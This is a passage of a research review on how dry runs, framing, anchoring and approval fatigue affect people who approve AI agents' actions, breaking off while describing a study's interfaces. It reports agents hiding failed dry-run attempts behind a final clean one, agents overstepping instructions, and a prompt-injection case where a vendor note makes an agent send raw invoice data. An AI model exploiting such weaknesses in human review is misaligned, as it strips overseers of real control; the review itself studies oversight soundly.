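In 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune. They spun the wheel in front of each group and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on. Then they asked people to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel showed 10, and 45 when it showed 65. Offering money for accurate answers didn't reduce the effect.

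Anchoring has replicated well. In the Many Labs project, laboratories repeated well-known psychology experiments and found larger anchoring effects than the original studies had. People who read that Mount Everest is more than 2,000 feet high guessed 11,800 feet on average, while people who read that it is less than 45,500 feet high guessed 34,500. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results and finds an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remains large after correction for publication bias. The effect was smaller, or absent, when the anchor was a random number or when people had an incentive to be accurate.

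The numbers in a dry run are rarely random. If a dry run reports that a migration will change 12 rows, an approver who had guessed 500 should move their estimate towards 12. How far to move it depends on how accurate such reports usually are, and the wheel experiment can't show that because its number carried no information.

An approver also has to give a yes or no rather than an estimate. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) tested whether anchoring affects decisions as well as estimates. They described to family doctors in Iowa a patient who might have a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Some doctors first considered whether the chance of a clot was above or below 1%, and others whether it was above or below 90%. The low-anchor group then estimated the chance at 23% on average and the high-anchor group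 at 53%, yet both chose equally aggressive treatment. The pattern was the same when HIV-positive patients judged the risk to a partner after a condom broke. Their estimates were 43% with the low anchor and 64% with the high one, but the anchor didn't detectably change the action they recommended.

A likely reason is that doctors have fewer options when choosing a treatment than when estimating a risk, so different estimates can lead to the same decision. About two thirds of the doctors chose tests and nothing stronger, and a doctor who orders a lung scan at a 23% risk would probably order one at 53% too. This can't be the whole explanation, because Brewer and colleagues found that, among doctors who gave similar estimates, those with the low anchor chose somewhat more aggressive treatment. Perhaps the anchor changed the number doctors wrote down more than it changed what they believed.

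An anchor in dollars can affect a judgement about causes. The Decision Lab's *Does Anchoring Work In The Courtroom?* describes a study in which 56 mock jurors considered a claim that a birth control pill had caused a woman's cancer. Those who read that she wanted 20,000 dollars were less confident that the pill was to blame than those who read that she wanted 5 million. But confidence is another estimate, so the result doesn't show that the anchor changes verdicts.

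If decisions do follow estimates, an anchor changes a decision only when it moves the approver's estimate across their cut-off, so it is most likely to affect borderline plans. Suppose an approver refuses any migration they think has more than a 5% chance of losing data. If an agent's optimistic forecast lowers their estimate from 50% to 20%, they will still refuse, but if it lowers their estimate from 8% to 3%, they will approve a plan they would otherwise have refused.

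### "Passed 95" or "failed 5"

"Passed 95 of 100 rehearsals" and "failed 5 of 100 rehearsals" describe the same result. People can react differently to two such descriptions, an effect psychologists call attribute framing. In a 1988 study, people rated beef as tastier and higher in quality when it was labeled "75% lean" than when it was labeled "25% fat". A 1998 review by Levin and colleagues lists more than 30 studies that found effects of this kind.

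*Impact of Extreme Decisions and Extreme Probabilities on Attribute Framing Effects* (Kerler, Allport and Fleming, 2015) describes an experiment that comes close to a dry run. In it, 183 people made the final decision on a new clothing line at a fictional company. The company's software had simulated the project 10,000 times against three financial targets. Some participants saw the percentage of simulations that met each target, and others saw the percentage that missed it.

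People who saw success rates were more likely to approve the project, both when all three measures favoured it and when all three counted against it. A change in people's cut-off for approval would produce this pattern. The success rates were between 55% and 58% for the good project and between 42% and 45% for the bad one, so the cases were less clear than the paper's word "extreme" suggests. In another version the rates were 10% or 90%, with mixed evidence overall, and the wording still made a difference. The same effect may well occur with a dry run that passes 95 times in 100.

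Wording seems to matter less when the stakes are high. *Impact of Framed Information and Project Importance on Capital Budgeting Decisions* (Kerler, Allport and Fleming, 2012), an earlier experiment with 173 people, found that wording influenced approval of unimportant projects but not of important ones. In a later study by the same researchers, having to justify the decision to a superior didn't remove the effect. Framing may also affect what people think more than what they do. Across studies of food labels, it changed attitudes to a product, but its average effect on intentions was close to zero.

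The wording could also affect attention. Dunegan (1993), in *Framing, Cognitive Modes, and Image Theory*, found signs that people think more deliberately when information is framed negatively and more automatically when it is framed positively. If that holds for approvers, "passed 95 of 100" would reduce the scrutiny they still give the plan, as well as shift their cut-off for approving it.

Reacting to the wording is sometimes reasonable. Sher and McKenzie argued in 2006 that a speaker's choice of wording can reveal what the speaker thinks. A colleague who volunteers that a plan failed five rehearsals is probably worried about it, and it makes sense to take that worry into account. This reasoning works less well for software. If a tool reports every result as a number of passes, the choice to count passes rather than failures tells the approver nothing about the particular plan.

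### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation and stop looking for other evidence. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation. An approver who overlooks a broken billing job because the rehearsal came out clean makes an error of omission. An approver who allows a deletion because the agent labels it safe, even though the names of live tables are plainly visible, makes an error of commission.

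According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, both novices and experts make these errors, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent them. They attribute much of the problem to attention. People monitor a machine less closely when they have other tasks to do at the same time, as many users of coding agents do.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a flight simulation in which students monitored gauges, some with a computer aid that prompted them when something needed a response and some without. When an event needed a response but the aid gave no prompt, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid on the same events.

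These two figures correspond to $r$ and $h$, the catch rates on missed harms with a dry run and on all harms without one. With $h$ at 97% and $r$ at 59%, the condition for a dry run to help is

$$s(q - 0.97) > (1-s)(0.97 - 0.59).$$

Even if people noticed every harm that the dry run revealed ($q = 1$), the detection rate $s$ would have to be above about 93% for the dry run to help. The threshold is so high because students were nearly perfect without the aid, so it could add almost nothing. An approver who catches only 45% of harms unaided has much less to lose. The experiment is better evidence that attention can fall sharply than that dry runs usually do harm.

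More recent work uses language models instead of gauges. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. The doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly wrong advice scored 73.3%. Both groups had advice, so the trial doesn't show how either would have done without it.

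Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, will require providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which the Act calls automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much if Parasuraman and Manzey are right that instructions don't prevent the bias.

### What passing tests do to code reviewers

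Programmers have long approved changes that a computer has already tested. On sites such as GitHub, a programmer proposes a change to shared code in a pull request. As part of continuous integration, automated tests run on a copy of the code, and the page shows a green tick if they pass or a red cross if they fail. A colleague then reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the main version.

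In a study of 64,865 pull requests from 69 open-source projects, Zampetti and colleagues (2019) found that changes that passed their tests were more likely to be merged, although other features of the process mattered more to the decision (*A Study on the Interplay between Pull Request Review and Continuous Integration Builds*). This doesn't show that seeing a passing result influences reviewers. Good code is more likely both to pass its tests and to deserve merging, so passing changes would be merged more often even if reviewers never looked at the test results.

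Comparing projects before and after they introduce automated tests avoids part of this problem. *The Silent Helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020) did this for 685 GitHub projects. After the change, reviewers and code authors exchanged up to one fewer comment per pull request on average, while the code authors revised their work about as much as before. The tests may have caught problems that reviewers used to point out, which would reduce reviewers' work without making the review worse. Reviewers may also have read less closely. A count of comments can't distinguish between these explanations, and a project that introduces testing often changes other habits around the same time.

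Experiments can separate them, because the researchers plant the bugs and decide what each reviewer sees. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, asked 85 developers to review code, and showed some of them an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug. When the comment concerned a kind of bug that reviewers don't normally look for, those who saw it were more likely to find another bug of that kind, and no worse at finding other kinds. In the terms used here, the comment raised the catch rate on the type of harm it revealed without lowering $r$.

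A full AI review had a less favourable effect. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Tufano and colleagues had 29 experienced developers review programs, either unaided or starting from a review written by a language model. Those given the automated review concentrated on the places it had flagged instead of searching the rest of the code. They reported more minor problems than unaided reviewers, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Unlike a single comment, a full review covers the whole program, so developers may have assumed that any passage it didn't mention was fine. That would explain the difference between the two experiments, but neither tested it.

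Reading order can also redirect attention. In an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, reported in *Test-Driven Code Review* (2019), developers who read the tests before the main code found more faults in the tests and the same share of bugs in the main code, but noticed fewer maintainability problems in the main code.

All three experiments changed what reviewers read, but none compared reviewers who saw passing tests with reviewers who didn't. To isolate the effect of passing tests, researchers would have to give two groups the same mix of faulty and sound changes, show the test results to only one group, and compare what each group approved.

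### How much more approval the evidence justifies

A passed test is evidence, so a sensible approver should approve more readily after one. An approver who ignored the result would turn away good work. Approval is biased only when it goes beyond what the evidence supports, so even if the group with the green tick missed more bugs, that wouldn't prove bias.

Signal detection theory can put a number on that point. Suppose that approving a harmful plan costs $k$ times as much as refusing a harmless one. In the model with two bell curves of equal width, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is

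$$c^* = \frac{1}{d'} \ln \frac{P(\text{harmless})}{k\,P(\text{harmful})}.$$

For an approver with a $d'$ of 1.5, in a setting where 5% of plans are harmful and $k$ is 19, the best cut-off is zero. The approver then refuses 77% of harmful plans and 23% of harmless ones. The dry run in the earlier example reveals 60% of harms and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless plans. A clean result lowers the risk that a plan is harmful from 5% to 2.2%, which raises the best cut-off to 0.58. An approver using that cut-off refuses only 57% of harmful plans with clean dry runs, and 9% of harmless ones.

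Remaining scrutiny has dropped by 20 percentage points, but this approver has become a better judge. After an alarm, the best cut-off moves the other way, and the approver refuses 99% of the harmful plans. Over all plans, the approver now refuses 82% of the harmful ones, up from 77%, and 13% of the harmless ones, down from 23%. The calculation assumes that the approver reads as carefully as before and that the harms the dry run misses are no harder to spot than the others. If so, a cut-off above 0.58 after a clean result would be overreliance, and one below that would be excessive caution.

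Few of the studies allow a comparison like this. The framing experiments come closest to showing bias, because the two descriptions contain the same figures and should lead to the same decision unless the wording itself gives a hint. The wheel of fortune experiment is equally clear evidence of bias in estimates. Skitka and colleagues found errors of commission in which students followed the aid when it contradicted gauges they knew to be completely reliable, which no reasonable weighing of the evidence would justify. Defaults and the trial with the Pakistani doctors are harder to classify. Following a default is often wise when it is a recommendation from someone well informed. In the trial, the advice was wrong in half the cases, which is much worse than the doctors had reason to expect from ChatGPT, so some of their errors may have come from trusting a source that was usually reliable.

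The approver also needs to know how many attempts the agent made before it got a clean result. An agent that fails a dry run will often revise its plan and try again, and it may report only the final run. Suppose the dry run misses 40% of harms at random, and the agent gets up to three attempts with plans that are all equally harmful. The chance that at least one attempt passes is $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. Nearly every harmless plan also passes within three attempts. A clean result then lowers the risk from 5% to only about 4%, but an approver who assumes there was only one run would put it at 2.2%.

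## Does watching a simulated outcome sharpen or distort people's sense of risk?

An approver who knows how many rehearsals there were still has to judge the risk from them. Psychology experiments on how people do this seem to conflict. In some, people who watched simulated outcomes understood the odds better than people who read a description. In others, seeing or imagining an outcome made it seem more likely than it was, or a series of good results made a real danger easy to ignore.

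### Learning the odds by watching

In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant a switch. The first choice is right only a third of the time, so switching wins two thirds of the time, though most people think it makes no difference. Someone who can't follow that argument can still play the game a few hundred times and notice that switching wins about twice as often as staying.

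Hogarth and Soyer (2010), in *Experiencing simulated outcomes*, gave seven well-known probability problems to people with different amounts of statistical training. Participants answered the problems with and without a simulation that showed outcomes one at a time. Even those who knew little about statistics made accurate judgements after using the simulation, and many preferred it to the written problem. A second experiment, in which people interpreted a statistical analysis before making investment decisions, gave a similar result.

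The same method could show an approver how far to trust a clean dry run. In the earlier example, the risk of harm after a clean result was 2.2%, which follows from Bayes' rule but is hard to guess. A simulation could draw a series of proposals that had clean dry runs, and about one in 46 would turn out harmful.

*Sequentially Simulated Outcomes* (Hogarth and Soyer, 2011) examines when experience gives more accurate judgements than description. A clear description is better than misleading experience, but valid experience can help when the description is hard to understand. Hogarth and Soyer (2015) propose that forecasters give decision makers a simulation to play with, because people estimate frequencies well when they get plenty of unbiased feedback.

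Sampling simulated outcomes can lead people to take more risk while judging that risk more accurately. Kaufmann, Weber and Haisley (2013), in *The Role of Experience Sampling and Graphical Displays on One's Investment Risk Appetite*, compared numbers, sampled returns, graphs and a "risk tool" that combined all three. Hertwig and Wulff (2021), in *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, describe how the tool worked. Students in Germany had 100 dollars to divide between a risk-free fund and a risky one. Each click drew a random possible return based on historical data and added it to a chart. Students who used the tool put more money into the risky fund than students who read a description, and estimated its average return and chance of a loss more accurately. So someone who approves more of an AI agent's actions after watching simulations may simply have learned that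 the risk is lower than they feared. The tool also drew a chart, though, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sampling.

A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible result drawn from a forecast. In 2015, Hullman, Resnick and Adar compared these plots with error bars and with violin plots, which show a whole distribution as a shape. People judged the relations between two or three uncertain quantities much more accurately with the animations. For most questions about a single quantity, they were about equally accurate with all three displays.

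Health researchers have had less success. Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher (2024), in *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability*, found 181 studies of graphics that showed people health risks, of which 24 used animation or interaction. Some of these simulated experience directly, for example with a slide show of people with and without a disease, or a dial that patients could spin as often as they liked. Compared with static pictures, these displays didn't improve people's knowledge, recall or perception of the risk. Some did better than numbers alone, but that comparison can't separate the effect of the animation from the effect of having a picture. In one study that used moving icons to convey randomness, people performed worse with the animation and preferred the static version.

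These static pictures were hard to improve on because a drawing of ten people, one of them ill, already makes a 10% risk plain. Simulation had more to add to error bars, which don't directly show how often one quantity will exceed another, and to the Monty Hall problem, where the answer isn't apparent from the wording. This explanation fits Hogarth and Soyer's distinction between clear and unclear descriptions, but Ancker and colleagues leave open whether more sophisticated animations would work for health risks too.

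### How a few clean runs hide a rare harm

Suppose a migration loses data if it runs at the same time as a backup, which happens on 5% of occasions, and that each rehearsal has the same 5% chance of meeting the backup. A single rehearsal will come out clean 95% of the time. The chance that ten independent rehearsals all come out clean is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\%.$$

The table shows what approvers would see if each of them watched a given number of rehearsals of this migration.

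| Rehearsals | See no failure | See a rate below 5% | See exactly 5% | See a rate above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | impossible | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% | impossible | 40% |
| 20 | 36% | 36% | 38% | 26% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 44% | 18% | 38% |

If each approver watches ten rehearsals of the migration, six in ten approvers see no failures, and the other four see a failure rate at least twice the real one. The average of the rates they see is correct, but most approvers see too little risk.

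A 2004 experiment showed how much people's choices can change when they sample results instead of reading the odds. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two gambles. Half read the odds. The other half saw two buttons, and each click drew one result from the gamble behind that button. Clicking was free, and the students could continue until they felt ready to play one gamble for real money.

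In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who clicked. Across all six problems, the two groups' choices differed by 36 percentage points on average.

The students clicked a median of only 15 times across the two buttons, and 78% of them saw the rare result less often than its true odds implied. Their choices followed what they had seen. When the rare result was bad, students who had seen it too rarely chose that gamble 92% of the time, compared with 50% for the others. They seem to have responded fairly sensibly to samples that were misleading by chance.

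The 36-point difference was unusually large. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined 80 data sets and found an average difference of about 10 or 13 points, depending on how they measured it. The difference was about 20 points when people chose between a risky option and a certain one, and much smaller when both options were risky. Deciding whether to approve an agent's action is often closer to choosing between a risky option and a certain one, since refusing a migration, for example, usually leads to a predictable delay.

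People in these studies stopped after a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible result. They drew about two fewer samples per problem in the second half of a session than in the first. An approver with a long queue of requests may lose patience in the same way. Small samples also exaggerated the difference between options, which could make a close choice look easy. The typical gap between the two options' average returns was about 40% in the samples but 19% when calculated from the true odds.

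Too few draws can't fully explain the difference. When experimenters reduced or removed sampling error, for example by making everyone draw 100 times, a difference of about 15 points remained on average. One possible reason is that people give more weight to the latest results, but the evidence is split. Of 21 studies that Wulff and colleagues reviewed, ten found this effect, nine found none and two found the reverse.

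Part of the difference comes from the people who read the odds. In prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risks, a small stated probability counts for more than it should. A version they published in 1992 gives a probability $p$ the weight

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}},$$

with $\gamma$ at about 0.69 for losses. A stated 5% chance of a loss then carries a weight of about 11%. Suppose losing the data would cost ten times as much as delaying the migration. At 5%, the expected loss is half the cost of a delay, so approving is better. At 11%, it is slightly more than the cost of a delay, and the approver refuses. Reading "5% chance of data loss" could therefore make someone too cautious about the same migration that ten clean runs would make them too relaxed about.

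Professional experience may not correct this. Hertwig and Wulff give the example of a vaccine that causes a seizure in two children out of every 10,000. A doctor would have to give it 3,466 times to have an even chance of seeing a seizure. They also describe experiments in which a warning had less effect on people who had already taken the risk safely than on people who heard it at the start. An approver who has watched hundreds of harmless migrations might pay similarly little attention to a warning about the next one.

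### A single vivid story

Before the 1976 US presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. People who imagined Carter winning then thought his victory more likely than people who imagined Ford winning did. Carroll got a similar result with a college football team's coming season. Nobody had learned anything new about the candidates or the team. He suggested that imagining a result made it easier to bring to mind, and that people took this ease as a sign that it was likely.

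Imagining an event can affect what people do as well as how likely they think it is. In experiments that Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter published in 1982, people who imagined committing an armed robbery and getting arrested later gave higher estimates of the chance that this would happen to them. In another of the experiments, 47% of householders who imagined themselves enjoying the benefits of cable television later subscribed, compared with about 20% of those who only heard about the benefits.

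Explaining how an outcome could happen has a similar effect. In a 1991 review, Derek Koehler argued that people who explain or imagine an outcome temporarily treat it as true. They then interpret the evidence in its favour and have trouble considering alternatives. Asking them to explain the opposite outcome can weaken the effect.

An agent's written plan for a migration usually explains how each step leads to the finished result, so an approver who follows the explanation is imagining success. Reading how the migration could collide with a backup would lead the approver to imagine failure instead, even if the chance of a collision were tiny.

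Animation can strengthen hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how an event ended to overestimate how likely that ending was beforehand. Neal Roese and colleagues (2006) studied this with traffic accidents, because lawyers sometimes show juries computer animations of a crash. The bias was more than twice as large when people watched an animation of the accident as when they read a description with diagrams. People who saw the vehicles converging in an animation that stopped just before the crash, without learning how it ended, judged a crash even more likely than people who knew that it had happened.

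Most dry runs for AI agents produce text, such as a list of changed files, which doesn't show anything moving towards a collision. The finding is more relevant to an agent that shows a recording of itself using a website, or to a robot that rehearses a movement in a simulator. A smooth recording of either might make success feel inevitable, but this is a guess, because Roese and colleagues tested accidents.

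People also shift their expectations towards a simulated result when it is a number. In *An Interactive Simulation to Change Outcome Expectancies and Intentions in Adults*, a study about type 2 diabetes, people drew the change in blood sugar they expected, watched a simulation, and drew their expectation again. At first, they expected a reduction about twice the size of the simulated one. After they watched the simulation, the average gap between their expectations and the simulated result shrank by about a quarter. That is an improvement if the simulation was accurate, but an inaccurate one might have shifted their expectations just as far. Because the study compared people only with their own earlier answers, it doesn't show whether reading the number would have had the same effect.

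### Judging a plan by how it turned out

Baron and Hershey (1988) asked students to rate how good various decisions were. In one case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. His doctor decided to operate. Students rated that decision as better when the man survived than when he died, although the doctor knew the same things in both versions. This effect is called outcome bias. Aiyer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with several hundred people online and found the bias again, even among people who said that outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings.

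An approver who sees a migration succeed in rehearsal may similarly conclude that the agent planned it well, though this isn't always a mistake. The students already knew the risk of the operation, so they learned nothing more about the decision from one patient's survival. An approver usually doesn't know how risky a migration is, and a rehearsal is partly a way to find out.

The useful question is how much the result should change the approver's mind. Suppose the approver thinks there is an even chance that the migration has the backup problem, and that otherwise it never fails. After $n$ clean rehearsals, the chance that it has the problem is

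$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95^n}{0.5 \times 0.95^n + 0.5}.$$

The probability that the fault is present is 49% after one clean run, 37% after ten and 0.6% after a hundred. One clean run is almost no evidence against this fault, although it would be strong evidence against one that made the migration fail every time. An approver who goes from "maybe" to "fine" after a single success is probably treating the two faults alike.

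### One rehearsal or a hundred

The two bodies of research conflict less than they seem to. Hogarth and Soyer's participants saw many results from a correct model of the problem, including bad results in their proper proportion. Carroll's participants imagined a single ending and learned nothing about how often it would occur. Hertwig and colleagues' students drew results from an accurate source, but too few of them. People seem reasonably good at estimating frequencies from the results they see, but they don't allow enough for those they haven't seen.

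No participant in these experiments was asked to approve an AI agent's action, so any prediction about approvers is an inference from studies of gambles, medical cases and probability puzzles.

After seeing one dry run without problems, an approver will probably underestimate the risk of a rare harm, because they have seen only a good outcome and nothing in the run suggests how else it could have ended. The effect should be weaker if they already know of a specific danger, such as the backup, and can check whether the dry run included it.

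After one failed rehearsal, approvers are more likely to overestimate the risk. The failure may be the only result they have seen, so a migration that loses data 5% of the time looks like one that always does. Hertwig and Wulff describe a related pattern, the hot-stove effect, named after a cat that burns itself on a stove and then avoids cold stoves too, so it never learns that most stoves are safe. The caution can fade if people can't avoid the risk. Young drivers in one study drove more carefully for at least two months after a severe collision, but some of their risky habits returned in the third month.

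Unlike the stove, a dry run lets the approver refuse the real migration and still rehearse it again, with little effort, to find out whether the failure was typical. Refusing after one failure may be right anyway, since a 5% chance of losing a production database is often too high.

Watching a hundred rehearsals would come closest to the conditions in which simulation helped. If the migration fails in about five of them, the approver has a fair idea of the risk. But few people would watch that many, since participants in the gambling studies usually stopped at around 20. Software could count the failures and report "failed 5 of 100", but the approver would then be reading a description again and might give the 5% too much weight, while watching the runs might lead them to give it too little. No experiment here shows which method would produce better approvals.

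If the test copy never runs the backup, an approver who has watched a hundred clean dry runs might take a written warning about the backup less seriously than someone who has seen none.

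## How well do people review the plans and actions of AI agents?

Several recent studies have counted what people missed when acting as approvers or in a similar role. None of them randomly assigned which approvers saw a dry run, and no other published experiment with human approvers seems to have done so. The evidence on dry runs is therefore indirect.

### One dangerous command among routine ones

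The largest study comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage.

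Testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode, the AI reviewer, blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and would have allowed six that testers blocked.

Testers also did worse later in sessions, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness could explain the drop, but the late group may also have been less careful from the start, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random.

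Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands either. If they refused about 3% of them, as people do with prompts in ordinary use, they were poor at telling harmful commands from harmless ones ($d'$ of about 0.8) and leaned heavily towards approval ($c$ of about 1.5). The drop from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret, because refusals of harmless commands may have fallen too. If those stayed at 3%, $d'$ fell from about 0.9 to 0.2. If they fell from 3% to 0.5% over the session, $d'$ didn't change and the testers only became more lenient.

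The testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects, but the planted commands were probably easier to spot than most real harms. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version of the AI reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, compared with 11% of the planted commands in this study. Anthropic also had a reason to want this result, since it used the study to justify making auto mode the default.

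The testers in this experiment saw only a command, not a dry run, so the result is an estimate of $h$, the share of harms that approvers catch without a dry run. When $h$ is 13.6%, a dry run can displace very little scrutiny. If it reveals 60% of harms, approvers need to notice only 23% of those to do better than they would without it, even if they catch nothing else. The greater danger is that people who approve a plainly dangerous command without reading it will also approve it without reading a report of its effects.

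People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required, for a $d'$ of about 1.8. They read plain descriptions of each action, had no other work to do and finished in about 11 minutes. Roughly one in three of the actions they reviewed was unwanted, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a whole session.

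### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar prompts. In a survey before the experiment in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them.

Many people stop answering prompts. In 80 of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had switched to a mode that approves everything. According to Anthropic, about a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in such a mode, and 62% of users have used it or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. The approval rate for prompts therefore leaves out many of the people who were most tired of them.

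*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people over time, across a total of 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they left 22% fewer comments on individual lines. The size of a typical change stayed the same. In the same projects and period, approval of code written by people fell, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything.

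That pattern fits both fatigue and learning. A reviewer who finds that an agent's code is usually right should approve more of it and will have less to comment on. To separate the two, someone would have to check whether the code approved later contained more faults. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns against treating repeated approval as a sign of growing trust, because it may come from habit or from a need to keep working.

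Fewer prompts didn't lead to better decisions in Yan's experiment, which suggests that fatigue wasn't the whole problem. For a second group, an AI reviewer handled eight harmless actions and asked participants about the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. These participants blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the people who had answered all 18 prompts.

A third group first wrote rules for which kinds of action the agent could always take, could never take or had to ask about. They mostly chose "ask". They answered 10.9 prompts on average and approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action by hand. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel that part of the checking was already done, as a clean dry run might. This is only a guess, because the rules determined which prompts people saw,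 and Yan recruited some of this group later than the others.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic presents this as evidence that people examine plans more closely, which probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues point out that plans and previews of file changes give approvers the most information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. The rejection rate for plans also shows that users are willing to say no to Claude Code.

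However, length alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose someone objects to 3% of individual steps, whether they see them in a prompt or a plan, and rejects any plan with at least one step they object to. If the objections are independent, the share of 16-step plans they reject is

$$1 - 0.97^{16} \approx 39\%.$$

This person pays exactly the same attention to each step in both cases.

Rejecting a plan also means something different from rejecting a command. Users often reject a plan because they want a revised one, with a smaller scope or a different method. The agent hasn't started work, so asking for changes disrupts little, whereas rejecting a command interrupts a job already under way. Plans are also rarer than commands, so reviewing them causes less fatigue, and the people who ask for plans may be more careful or have harder tasks.

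Nobody sorted these plans and commands into harmful and harmless, so users could reject 39% of plans for reasons of taste and still approve every harmful one. For a fair comparison, researchers would put the same fault in a plan and in a single command, then count how often people caught it in each.

### Plans that only look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) used plans of known quality. In the study, 248 people did six everyday tasks with an agent, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. About half the participants could edit the plan before the agent carried it out. Within each half, some could correct the agent's actions one by one and the others had to accept them, which made four groups of about 60.

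Three of the agent's plans were flawed and three were sound. Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result. Among the 127 people who couldn't edit, an average of 13% distrusted the flawed plans and 13% distrusted the sound ones, which gives a $d'$ of zero.

The flaws in the plans were hard to see. For example, the currency plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it never made the second transaction. A tutorial had explained this rule, but the plan still seemed sensible. He and colleagues think the plans' clear, logical structure misled people.

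The quality of a plan also didn't reliably predict whether the agent would get the right result. Without any help, the agent got the right result 78% of the time from the flawed plan for paying a credit card bill, but only 6% of the time from the sound plan for the trip, because it kept choosing an itinerary that didn't match the request. Most people rightly trusted the trip plan, and reading it more carefully would not have warned them of the failure, because the fault arose only when the agent acted.

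Being able to edit the plans didn't reliably help either. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. In the currency task, no run succeeded with the original plan, and 10% to 13% of runs succeeded after editing. But people also edited plans that needed no changes. The alarm plan started with the top score of 5, and editing lowered the average to 4.3 in one group and 4.8 in the other. The success rate for that task fell from about 92% to 78%. The average quality of the other two sound plans also fell.

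Correcting the agent's actions was more useful for the trip task, where it raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%. Participants who did this could see which itinerary the agent had picked, while the plan only included a step for picking one. Across all six tasks, though, neither kind of involvement clearly improved results or made people's trust more accurate.

A written plan is a dry run in the broad sense, but every participant saw one, so the experiment can't show whether people judge better with a plan than without. Participants also only said whether they trusted the plan and didn't have to approve or refuse it. GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, whose plans probably have fewer flaws but are at least as convincing. He and colleagues suggest that an agent could first simulate the whole job and show the user the plan and the simulated result. That would be a much fuller dry run,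 but they didn't test it.

### Telling the approver what the action would do

Of the four main studies, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a dry run. In one of its scenarios, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. A malicious instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved this recipient and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

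Eighty unpaid volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface:

- The bare prompt gave a short description of the action.
- The second interface added exact details, such as the file and the recipient.
- The third added the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done, in order.
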